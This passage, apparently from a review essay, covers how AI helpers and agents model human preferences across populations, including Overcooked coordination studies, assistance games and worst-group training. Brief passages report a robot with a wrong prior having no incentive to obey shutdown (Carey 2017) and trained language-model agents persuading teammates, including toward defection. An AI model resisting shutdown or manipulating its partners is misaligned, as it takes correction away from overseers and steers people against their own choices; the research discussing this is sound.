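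In this idealised case, anyone who knew the reward could recover the correct estimate of 60% by dividing the odds by 7.4. Shapira and colleagues also argue that real post-trained models keep the relevant knowledge, because general damage would have made them worse at everything. That is a good argument against general damage, but the models could still have lost knowledge about grudges in particular. Even when the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, the base model still won 105 of 108 comparisons.

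*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but very general effect. Its data set, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Training models to follow instructions made them worse at predicting these responses by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training them to reason made them worse by 0.14. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the loss grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Overconfidence can't fully explain the loss, because it wouldn't make a model pick the most likely response less often, as post-training did.

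Other results favour post-training. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions in 20 data sets. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular scores 0. Training to follow instructions raised the score of the largest Qwen2.5 model from 13.3 to 27.6, and large post-trained models generally beat their base versions. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on questions that divided people, because it made models underestimate the disagreement. Such a model might correctly predict that most people in a town want company but greatly underestimate how many want quiet.

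These studies may conflict partly because they measured the models' predictions differently. Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues used the probabilities that models assign to each possible response. Hu and colleagues did the same for base models but asked post-trained models to state percentages in words, after finding that this gave much better predictions. A post-trained model's response probabilities can therefore understate how well it can predict people. The tasks also differed, since SimBench has no repeated games. Asking post-trained models for stated percentages in the bargaining games would help show whether post-training removed information about how people retaliate or only kept it from showing in the response probabilities.

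### Too rational or too generous

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the predictions of models including GPT-4o with a large collection of human decisions. The models overestimated people's rationality, which is a different error from overestimating their kindness. When the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, their inferences resembled those people make, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs, where people make systematic mistakes. A model that projected its own answers onto people could therefore become worse at predicting their mistakes as it became more capable.

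The comparison of base and post-trained models supports the same conclusion. In games that people played once, post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.41) than base models' predictions did (0.28). In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to betray each other, so predicting it does not reflect an optimistic view of human nature.

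Evidence about generosity is thinner. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), three models told to play an unselfish receiver in a single trust game returned 37–50% of the money, while humans returned 20%. When told to be selfish, the models returned much less than humans did. Because the models were playing roles rather than predicting what people would do, the result suggests that they exaggerate both roles, but not that they predict people will be generous.

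Post-training can improve some kinds of social understanding. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) used false-belief tests, which ask, for example, where a person will look for an object that someone else moved in their absence. Post-training improved accuracy overall, but the gains depended on how the researchers set up the story.

What the training rewards probably matters most. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model that researchers had trained to predict participants' choices in psychology experiments. On experiments it hadn't trained on, its predictions were 0.28 standard deviations better than those of the model it was built from. Ordinary post-training made predictions worse, but by a smaller amount. Binz and colleagues also told ordinary models a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details, but this changed predictions of that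 person's choices by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on how different groups had answered 3,362 survey questions. This reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46%, and predictions also improved for surveys and groups that weren't in the training data.

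## Agents trained with one set of partners and paired with another

An agent can know exactly what its partners want and still work badly with them. Agents usually learn to cooperate by training with other agents, often copies of themselves, and they pick up habits that suit those partners. These habits may not suit people who pursue the same goal differently.

### How a habit forms

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen whose floor is a ring around a central counter. In each round, each cook goes clockwise or anticlockwise. If they go the same way, they deliver a soup worth 1 to each. If they go opposite ways, they collide and get nothing.

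Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself, and each gets a reward of 1 if they go the same way and 0 otherwise. At the start, by chance, both go clockwise 52% of the time, so the average reward is 0.52 for going clockwise and 0.48 for going anticlockwise. If training makes each action more common in proportion to its average reward, the odds of going clockwise, initially 0.52/0.48, are squared. The copy changes in the same way, which raises the average reward for going clockwise, and the odds are squared again in the next round. The probability of going clockwise rises from 52% to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78%, 93% and 99%. By then the agent hardly ever meets a partner going the other way, so it gets almost no practice in noticing one and adjusting.

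A run that happens to start at 48% ends up anticlockwise. Each agent scores perfectly when paired with a copy of itself (the self-play score), but the two collide every time they are paired with each other (the cross-play score). If 70% of people go anticlockwise, the clockwise agent delivers soup with only the other 30%, even though it is right that everyone wants soup.

Self-play has produced excellent players of Go and other competitive games, but it can fail in cooperative ones. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In their competitive example, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

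### Overcooked with human partners

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of Overcooked that later researchers used to study altruism. Each soup takes three onions and earns the team 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a network to imitate the players in half of those games. One agent practised with this network, a second with copies of itself, and a third in a small population of agents that trained together.

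The agents that had never trained with human-like partners did very well with agents of their own type but much worse with a network that stood in for a human by imitating the other half of the recordings. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitation of human play scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

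The advantage over the self-play agent was significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With uncooperative games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The imitation was also a poor model of people in two of the kitchens, and the agent that relied on it did worse there.

The self-play agents had habits like the one in the ring example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with a human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for the person to empty it while that person filled the other. The agent trained with the imitation used both pots and could either lead or follow.

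The gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, probably because people learn how their partner behaves. In the smallest kitchen, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and players noticed this and stayed out of the way. An agent with a poor model of its partner can therefore still score well if the partner adapts to it.

Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation, that practising with an erratic imitation simply exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent across many kitchens to see whether self-play would then produce more human-like habits.

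### Training with varied partners

If half of the training partners go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, an agent that always goes in the same direction delivers an average of 5 soups in ten rounds. An agent that guesses in the first round and then follows its partner delivers an average of 9.5, so training with varied partners rewards the agent for watching what its partner does.

Fictitious Co-Play gets varied partners by training several self-play agents from different random starts and saving copies at different points in training, so that some partners are less skilled (*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, 2024). Other methods reward partners for scoring well with their own copies and badly with everyone else. But Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* that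 partners can earn this reward by learning a secret handshake and sabotaging the game for anyone who doesn't give it.

Their own method first trains a model to generate cooperative partners, then freezes it. A second program searches among the partners this model can produce for those with the greatest regret, which is

partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

An anticlockwise partner has a regret of 1 with a clockwise agent, so the search finds it and the agent has to learn to deal with it. A partner that stands still scores 0 with anyone, so its regret is 0 and the search does not select it. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring partner instead, they did find partners like this, including one that stood in a corner.

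Forty people played with the resulting agent and five others. In a kitchen with two possible recipes, the agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In a simpler kitchen, it did no better than the two strongest alternatives, perhaps because all three scored close to the maximum.

In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained an agent with a small set of skills and rewarded it for using them consistently across partners who behave alike. The table compares its average scores with those of HiPT, an earlier method. Nineteen people completed the study.

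| Kitchen | HiPT with people | New agent with people | New agent with imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 150 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 113 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 44 |

The new agent did better with people in every kitchen, but the last column does not reliably predict the one before it. The imitation's best kitchen was Cramped Room, while people did best in Asymmetric Advantages by a wide margin. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how learned models and real players divided up the cooking and delivering, and similarly found that the models' behaviour did not cover the range of what people did. An agent that works well with an imitation of people may therefore still be unprepared to work with real people.

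In the most recent of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained several self-play agents across many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The first stage, which is close to the experiment Carroll and colleagues had suggested, helped but did not get rid of arbitrary habits. In one ring-shaped kitchen, some of the self-play agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

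Those habits lowered scores in a simpler game, in which two agents earned a reward only if both went to the same one of two locations and stayed there. When partners and locations were both unfamiliar, agents trained by self-play in varied environments scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score in both, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of the other five agents had trained in them. People also rated it the most adaptable. It predicted their next movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a player's skill loosely matched the experience that players reported. In one situation, it left its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled enough to finish the soup, but went to complete another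 pot if the partner was a beginner.

This is good evidence that varied training can teach an agent to learn about its partner during a game. But the estimate captured general skill rather than a particular partner's intentions, and Zhang and colleagues say that performance depends on how varied the training is. People may still have an advantage over longer periods. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one episode to the next as they developed shared strategies, while human-AI pairs performed at a constant level.

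### Predicting actions and knowing wants

Nearly all of these experiments give both players the same reward, so they test whether an agent can predict what its partner will do, but not whether it can learn what its partner wants. The 2023 study of biased humans is a partial exception, because its agents were trained with partners that had private rewards and penalties, such as gaining or losing 5 points for picking up an onion.

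An agent can learn to predict its partners' actions without learning what they want. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) describes a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. Some partners get 4 if the agent chooses B and 2 if it chooses A, and for others these payoffs are reversed. A partner's choice doesn't affect their own payoff, so it need not reveal which kind of partner they are. If every partner always chooses B, the agent can predict their actions perfectly. But however many games it watches, it can only guess what they want, and half the time it gives them 2 instead of 4. The agent in the ring kitchen, by contrast, knows what its partner wants but can't reliably predict their actions.

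Groups of people who work well together usually have some way of revealing what they need. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the example of two surgeons, one experienced and one not. Each gets a payoff of 7 if both work cautiously, but only 3 if the experienced surgeon works fast while the other is cautious. Surgeons might start cautiously and speed up over several operations to signal their experience. Such signals can be arbitrary, and the paper proves that no strategy can reliably cooperate with every population of this kind without information about its conventions, even if the members are known to be rational and to get on well with one another.

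An agent can learn the conventions by watching members of the population work together, but imitating them through a long relationship takes a great deal of data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the relationship. In the paper's solution, the agent imitates a member of the population only until its partner has had a chance to steer the pair towards a good outcome. It then picks one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner chose it, and keeps behaving as it did when the partner took that action. On average, a partner who adapts sensibly will do nearly as well as before, even though the agent never estimates the partner's utility function.

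The guarantee requires partners who keep adapting and who cooperate successfully with one another. It also requires recordings from the population the agent will work with. An agent that learned one hospital's signals could misread those of another, and interpret a surgeon's caution as inexperience when the surgeon was only being polite to a new colleague.

### Partners with mixed motives

Partners can also differ in how much they care about each other. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a social value orientation, which they expressed as a target angle. An agent at 0° wants all the reward for itself, one at 45° wants an equal division, and one at 90° wants everything to go to others. Each agent maximised

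own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where w sets how much the division matters to it. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies if someone takes the last one. Cleanup, like the river game that Mohamed and colleagues used, needs somebody to do the cleaning. The table shows the average total reward per group.

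| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Varied, averaging 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations produce more general and more successful behaviour. The table supports this only weakly. The only two rows with the same average differ little compared with the variation between populations. The populations with the large difference in Cleanup differ in average as well as variety, and there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. The behaviour of the uniform altruists is more informative. A few of them did the work for everyone, whoever else was in the group, while the rewards went to a small number of agents. They had learned fixed roles by training only among altruists, much as cooks learn a fixed direction through self-play.

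Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that works out its partners' motives instead. The Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + sum over others of Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is agent j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It therefore has a different altruism weight for each partner, and revises it after every action it sees.

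Suppose the Reciprocator can pay 1 to give a partner 3. It gives if 3B is greater than 1, so B has to be above one-third. It starts with B at 50%. Suppose it divides the rest equally between a selfish partner and an unconditional altruist, who values everybody's payoff equally, and that agents act against their intentions 5% of the time. One refusal from a new partner then lowers B to 9%, and the Reciprocator stops giving. One gift raises B to 66%. Further gifts barely change it, because an altruist would have given too. A reciprocating partner and an altruist behave differently after the Reciprocator itself has refused, when only the altruist is likely to keep giving.

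The Reciprocator also has to consider what its partner believes about it, because a partner that refuses to cooperate may be selfish or may be another Reciprocator that has mistaken it for a selfish agent. In simulated evolution, where more successful strategies became more common, the Reciprocator outcompeted simple rules such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions.

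This is evidence against the idea that selection for cooperation generally makes agents' models of others less accurate, because the agents with better models of others' motives won. However, selection rewarded the agents' own payoffs, and the winner was not an altruist. Under its formula, the winner gives no weight to a partner's payoff once it is certain that the partner is an unconditional altruist. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a parochial cooperator.

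The Bayesian Reciprocator is also given the value of each outcome to everyone, and infers only how much its partners care about others. The researchers deliberately left out personal tastes, such as food preferences. The agent could learn which of the spiders were generous, but somebody would have to tell it how much live prey was worth to them.

### From the Red-Black Game to Sugarscape

The most striking evidence that cooperation can carry over to a new setting comes from *You Only Align Once*, in which Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion from the Red-Black Game. Two teams of five repeatedly vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6.

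The researchers then put the model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Most have to trade, and either side can break its promise. Both the trained and untrained populations had instructions to exploit others. Trained agents completed trades in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents, and 85% of trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of untrained agents.

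The agents played a new game with the same kind of partners they had in training. Each population consisted of 100 copies of one model with the same instructions, so the trained agents were trading with other trained agents. Their success in the new game therefore doesn't show that they could do well with different partners.

Another experiment mixed trained agents, this time with altruistic starting beliefs, into a population of untrained, neutral ones.

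| Trained share of population | Trained with neutral | Neutral with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% |

Trained agents succeeded in at least 97% of their encounters with each other, so their success rate fell by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points when they met a different kind of partner. They still did much better than neutral agents did with each other. This comparison is a fairer test of transfer, although some of the advantage may come from the altruistic starting beliefs rather than the training.

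Hsing and colleagues also changed the partners while keeping the original game. Adding one trained agent to a team of Llama models raised cooperation from about 65% to 92%. With Mistral models, cooperation rose from 36–46%, depending on the scenario, to 52–79%.

But the trained agents achieved this by changing what their teammates did, not by learning their habits. On a team with one trained agent, cooperation was 62% when that agent could argue its case and 38% when it could only announce its vote. An agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation among Llama models from 62% to 13%. Agents this persuasive can work well with new partners without knowing what those partners wanted before they met.

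## Methods for keeping a preference model accurate in a new population

Designers can broaden an agent's training, such as by choosing environments that reveal preferences the agent is uncertain about or by varying its partners. But training can't include everyone, so the agent also needs a way to help people whose preferences nobody anticipated. It could ask them what they want, hedge between groups, adapt its existing model, or help in ways that depend less on knowing their preferences.

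### Staying uncertain and asking

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, and both receive the human's reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each reward function the human might have, and updates it as the human acts. If the human drinks coffee every morning, the robot tries to get coffee for them, whereas a robot that adopted the human's rewards as its own would try to get coffee for itself. The more the robot in an assistance game learns about the human, the better it does.

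This is the updating model from the spider example, and a designer can use it to calculate when the helper should ask a question. Suppose the helper scores 1 for giving someone what they want and 0 for giving them the opposite, and loses 0.1 for asking. If it is 80% sure that a person wants company, its expected score is 0.8 from guessing and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from asking, so it asks. It would guess only if it were more than 90% sure.

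A helper with a fixed, averaged utility function never asks whether a person prefers company or quiet. Company scores higher than quiet under that function whatever the person answers, so asking would lower the helper's utility by 0.1 without changing its decision.

Even a helper that updates its beliefs may not ask people what they want. If, after training, it assigns a 99% probability to people wanting company, its expected reward is 0.99 for guessing and only 0.9 for asking. It therefore guesses, but in the deployment population its guess is right 30% of the time.

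| Helper | Asks? | Average score in the training population | Average score in the deployment population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating, 80% sure of company | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fixed utility function | No | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Updating, 99% sure of company | No | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The overconfident helper can correct its estimate if it learns whether its guesses were right. Suppose its 99% estimate came from watching 98 people who all chose company, which gives 99/100 by Dawes's formula. After 15 visits in the new town, the estimate falls to about 90%, and the helper starts asking people what they want. If the estimate came from 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 wanted quiet, it takes about 15,000 visits to fall that far. If people are too polite to say that they wanted quiet, the helper never starts asking.

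Unreliable answers also reduce the value of asking. If people answer truthfully 88% of the time, asking is worth 0.88 − 0.1 = 0.78. The helper that is 80% sure then prefers to guess, although in the new population asking would yield 0.78 and guessing yields 0.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that learns from a person for a while and then works alone. They prove that its best policy in the second phase is to maximise the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it still considers possible. The robot no longer has a reason to ask about what it is unsure of, because nobody is there to answer. An assistance-game robot that stops receiving feedback when it is released therefore behaves like one with a fixed utility function, and a change of population reduces its performance just as much.

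While the human is still present, they have a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more to the person (1.02) than one of each (1.00). But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while making one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A robot that assumed people always make what they want most would misread this choice.

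### When corrections don't work

A robot can be impossible to correct even when it is less than 99% sure of the wrong goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The shape is either wide, with both remaining blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top.

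A literal-minded robot assumes that people place blocks to suit their goal without considering what the robot will infer. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could start in either place, so the robot expects them to start at the side half the time. If its initial probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises that to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

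The result is below one-half whenever b is below one-third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape will therefore build it whatever the person does. Assuming people are more rational doesn't help, because even a perfectly rational person who wants the tall shape has two equally good first moves.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to think about how it will interpret their actions. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, since the robot will then almost certainly put its own block at the side. Starting at the side is riskier for them, because the robot might put its block there too. The robot therefore concludes that a person who starts at the side wants the wide shape, unless it was already certain that they wanted the tall one. The researchers prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result if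 each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

The solution makes another assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices. A person who wants the tall shape but has never thought about signals will start at the side half the time, causing the robot to build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. That seems right for anyone who gets several tries, since they can learn what each move leads to, but no move works on a robot that interprets choices literally.

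Carey (2017) argues more generally in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot with the wrong prior or the wrong set of possible reward functions might not converge on the true one, and may then have no incentive to obey even a shutdown instruction.

### Assistance with a very large number of goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft in which the person might want any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can't see which structure the person wants, so a neural network estimates which type of block they want in each position and what they will do next. A search procedure uses those estimates to choose the assistant's moves.

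With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. The players were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

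The assistant had never seen the houses the players wanted, so this is good evidence that it can learn a new goal from what someone does. But those houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior suited them. The assistant also relied on a model of how people build, which Laidlaw and colleagues fitted to 18 sessions with five people and combined with planning. Models that built as efficiently as they could were much worse at predicting real players. A player who wanted something other than a house, or built in an unusual order, would be a harder test.

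Asking also becomes more complicated when the assistant serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to this case, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the assistant. For example, if the assistant plans one evening for two neighbours, the one who mildly prefers quiet may get it by claiming to hate company. Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own rewards, so exaggerating lowers those rewards.

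### Training for the worst-served group

A developer who can't ask the new population could instead prepare for a range of possible mixes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data. Worst-group training minimises the largest loss of any group:

minimise over u: the maximum over groups g of L_g(u)

Here L_g(u) is the loss for group g when the model uses the utility function u. For a choice between two options, the usual loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked.

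Suppose the groups in the company example are people who want company and people who want quiet. Ordinary training on the 80% population gives a utility difference of 1.39. Worst-group training gives a difference of zero, because any move away from zero helps one group and hurts the other.

| Fitted difference | Loss for people who want company | Loss for people who want quiet | Average loss in the training population | Average loss in the deployment population |
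|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.39 (ordinary training) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 0 (worst-group training) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average loss of any mix of the two groups can't exceed the loss of the worse-served group, so worst-group training guarantees an average loss of at most 0.69 however the mix changes. But a helper with a difference of zero can only choose at random, so it is right 50% of the time in both populations. The helper that always offers company is right 80% of the time in the training population and 30% in the deployment population. Worst-group training therefore lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points in the training population and raises it by 20 in the deployment population.

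The conflict arises because the model uses the same score for both groups. If it can take a person's group as an input, it can fit both, and worst-group training then mainly prevents it from fitting a small group poorly to fit a large one slightly better.

The method can also give too much weight to people whose choices contain little information. Suppose one group picks company 80% of the time, and a second group answers so hurriedly that it chooses at random. No model can reduce the second group's loss below 0.69, while the first group's could be as low as 0.50. Worst-group training therefore concentrates on the hurried group and sets the difference to zero, discarding the evidence from the first group's choices. A better objective subtracts the lowest achievable loss for each group, much as the search for difficult training partners used regret instead of raw scores. In this example, it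 gives a difference of 0.64.

Xu and colleagues' robust version of direct preference optimisation minimises the largest loss across all distributions of preferences within a chosen distance of the training data. It doesn't require named groups. In their experiments, it did better than the ordinary method when preferences changed between training and testing.

However, someone still has to choose the allowed distance. If the distance is KL divergence, a population in which 50% want company is 0.22 away from one in which 80% do, and a population in which 30% do is 0.58 away. The fitted difference is already zero once the allowed distance reaches 0.22, so a distance large enough to cover the deployment population leaves the helper unable to predict which option people prefer.

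Worst-group training also gives no guarantee about a group that is absent from the data. Suppose the developers have data from two towns, where 80% and 60% of people want company, and treat each town as a group. The worst-group fit matches the second town, with a difference of 0.41. The helper still offers company everywhere, so it is right 30% of the time in a third town where 30% of people want company. The guarantee covers only mixes of the first two towns, in which between 60% and 80% of people want company. For an agent trained for the worst-served of forty simulated societies, the guarantee likewise covers only mixes of those forty.

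### Adapting the model to new material

If developers can collect preferences from the new population, they can tune the model on them, as Oh and colleagues did with participants from seven countries. Often, though, they have only examples of the new material and no judgements of it. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares ways to adapt language models in this situation. In one test, models trained on summaries of informal Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. In another, models trained on answers to engineering questions had to answer questions about cooking.

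The most successful method was pseudo-labelling. A larger model writes a response to each new prompt, and the researchers label that response as preferred to the existing human-written one. The smaller model then learns from these pairs as though people had made the choices. The table shows how often another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged Llama-3.1-8B's summaries better than human ones.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
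|---|---|---|
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Imitating Reddit summaries, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Imitating both kinds of summary, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| Imitating pseudo-labelled news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Imitating pseudo-labelled news summaries, then DPO on pseudo-labels | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The second row shows the danger of relying on results from the original setting. A model trained on Reddit preferences won nearly 90% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but its win rate was more than 30 points lower on news. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked as well as all of it, giving the model that only imitated a win rate of 83.7% on news.

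The models trained on pseudo-labels also produced less varied summaries. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of the same article, a measure of how much their meanings differed fell to 0.06–0.07 after most kinds of pseudo-labelled training, compared with 0.30 for models that had imitated both kinds of human summary.

These win rates are weak evidence about what readers want, because no news reader expressed a preference at any stage. The researchers assumed that the larger model's summaries were better than the human ones, and the judge was another AI, GPT-5-nano. The scores show that the smaller model learned to write in a way that GPT-5-nano prefers. If developers adapted the helper with this method, and the larger model also predicted that everyone wants company, its labels would make the helper more confident in that mistake.

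Models trained on engineering answers did almost as well by this measure when they moved to cooking. But Karouzos and colleagues read the answers and found models treating cooking as engineering. One explained the vegetables under a roast turkey mainly as a way to manage fat, smoke and the risk of fire. The judge often scored such answers as helpful, even though they could omit things a cook might want to know, such as the vegetables' role in the gravy.

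### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Le and colleagues limit how far training can change a reward model. In their experiments, a small model learns from human preferences and then labels new comparisons, and a larger model learns from those labels. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Le and colleagues suspected that training on one data set replaces general features, which the larger model had acquired from a vast range of text, with features specific to that data set. They therefore added a penalty:

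total loss = preference loss + λ × D

D is the average squared distance between the model's internal activations and those of a frozen copy made before this training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called representation anchoring.

In one test, a Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 data set judged comparisons from another data set, Anthropic Helpful. Training with the penalty increased its accuracy advantage over the small model that had taught it from 1.5 to 8.2 percentage points. On HelpSteer3 itself, the advantage grew from 1.7 to 3.6 points. Across all the data sets and models tested, anchoring was the best method or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. The weakest of the three penalties tried on the Llama model worked best, which suggests that a slight penalty is enough for a reward model.

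Anchoring did not always work. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this. Le and colleagues also found that much of the remaining loss of accuracy between data sets persists when the larger model learns directly from the original labels.

Both studies test a change of data set or topic, not a change of people. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets differ in prompts, writing style, instructions to raters and what the raters preferred, and that their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. One of the data sets, UltraFeedback, consists of judgements by an AI. Anchoring could plausibly help with coincidental patterns, such as careful advice that happens to be formal in one data set. But it adds no information about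 what a new population wants, so if most people in the new town want quiet, the helper can't learn this by staying close to a model that lacks that information.

### Widening people's options

An assistant could also avoid the problem by relying less on preferences. Empowerment, which *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* offers as an alternative to learning others' values, measures how much a person's actions affect what happens to them later. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define it as the mutual information between the person's current action a and a later state s⁺:

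I(a; s⁺) = average of log₂ [ P(s⁺ given a) / P(s⁺) ]

With a logarithm to base 2, information is measured in bits. Suppose someone in a hallway is equally likely to choose the left or right door, and each leads to a different room. Their choice determines which room they end up in, so it carries 1 bit of information about the room. If the right-hand door jams half the times they try it and they go left instead, their choice carries 0.31 bits. If that door never opens, it carries none. An assistant that repairs the door therefore increases the person's empowerment without knowing which room they prefer.

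This avoids the simulated human's mistake about the spiders. An assistant designed to give spiders options would keep both live prey and prepared meals available, even if it did not know why anyone would choose live prey.

Myers and colleagues tested the idea in Overcooked, with a simulated cook that imitated human play. In one small kitchen, the cook scored 91 with an assistant that maximised its empowerment, 39 with one that tried to infer its rewards and 69 with one that acted at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0. The empowering assistant did better than random actions in both kitchens, so it did help the cook. But the assistant that inferred rewards was no better than random in either kitchen, so these results don't show that empowerment beats a good preference model. The tests also didn't include any real people.

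*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that helped people in a user study, but concludes that empowerment isn't the best approach when an assistant can infer someone's goal accurately. This suggests using empowerment as a fallback when an agent has reason to distrust its preference model, though the agent must first notice that the model is unreliable.

### What empowerment leaves out

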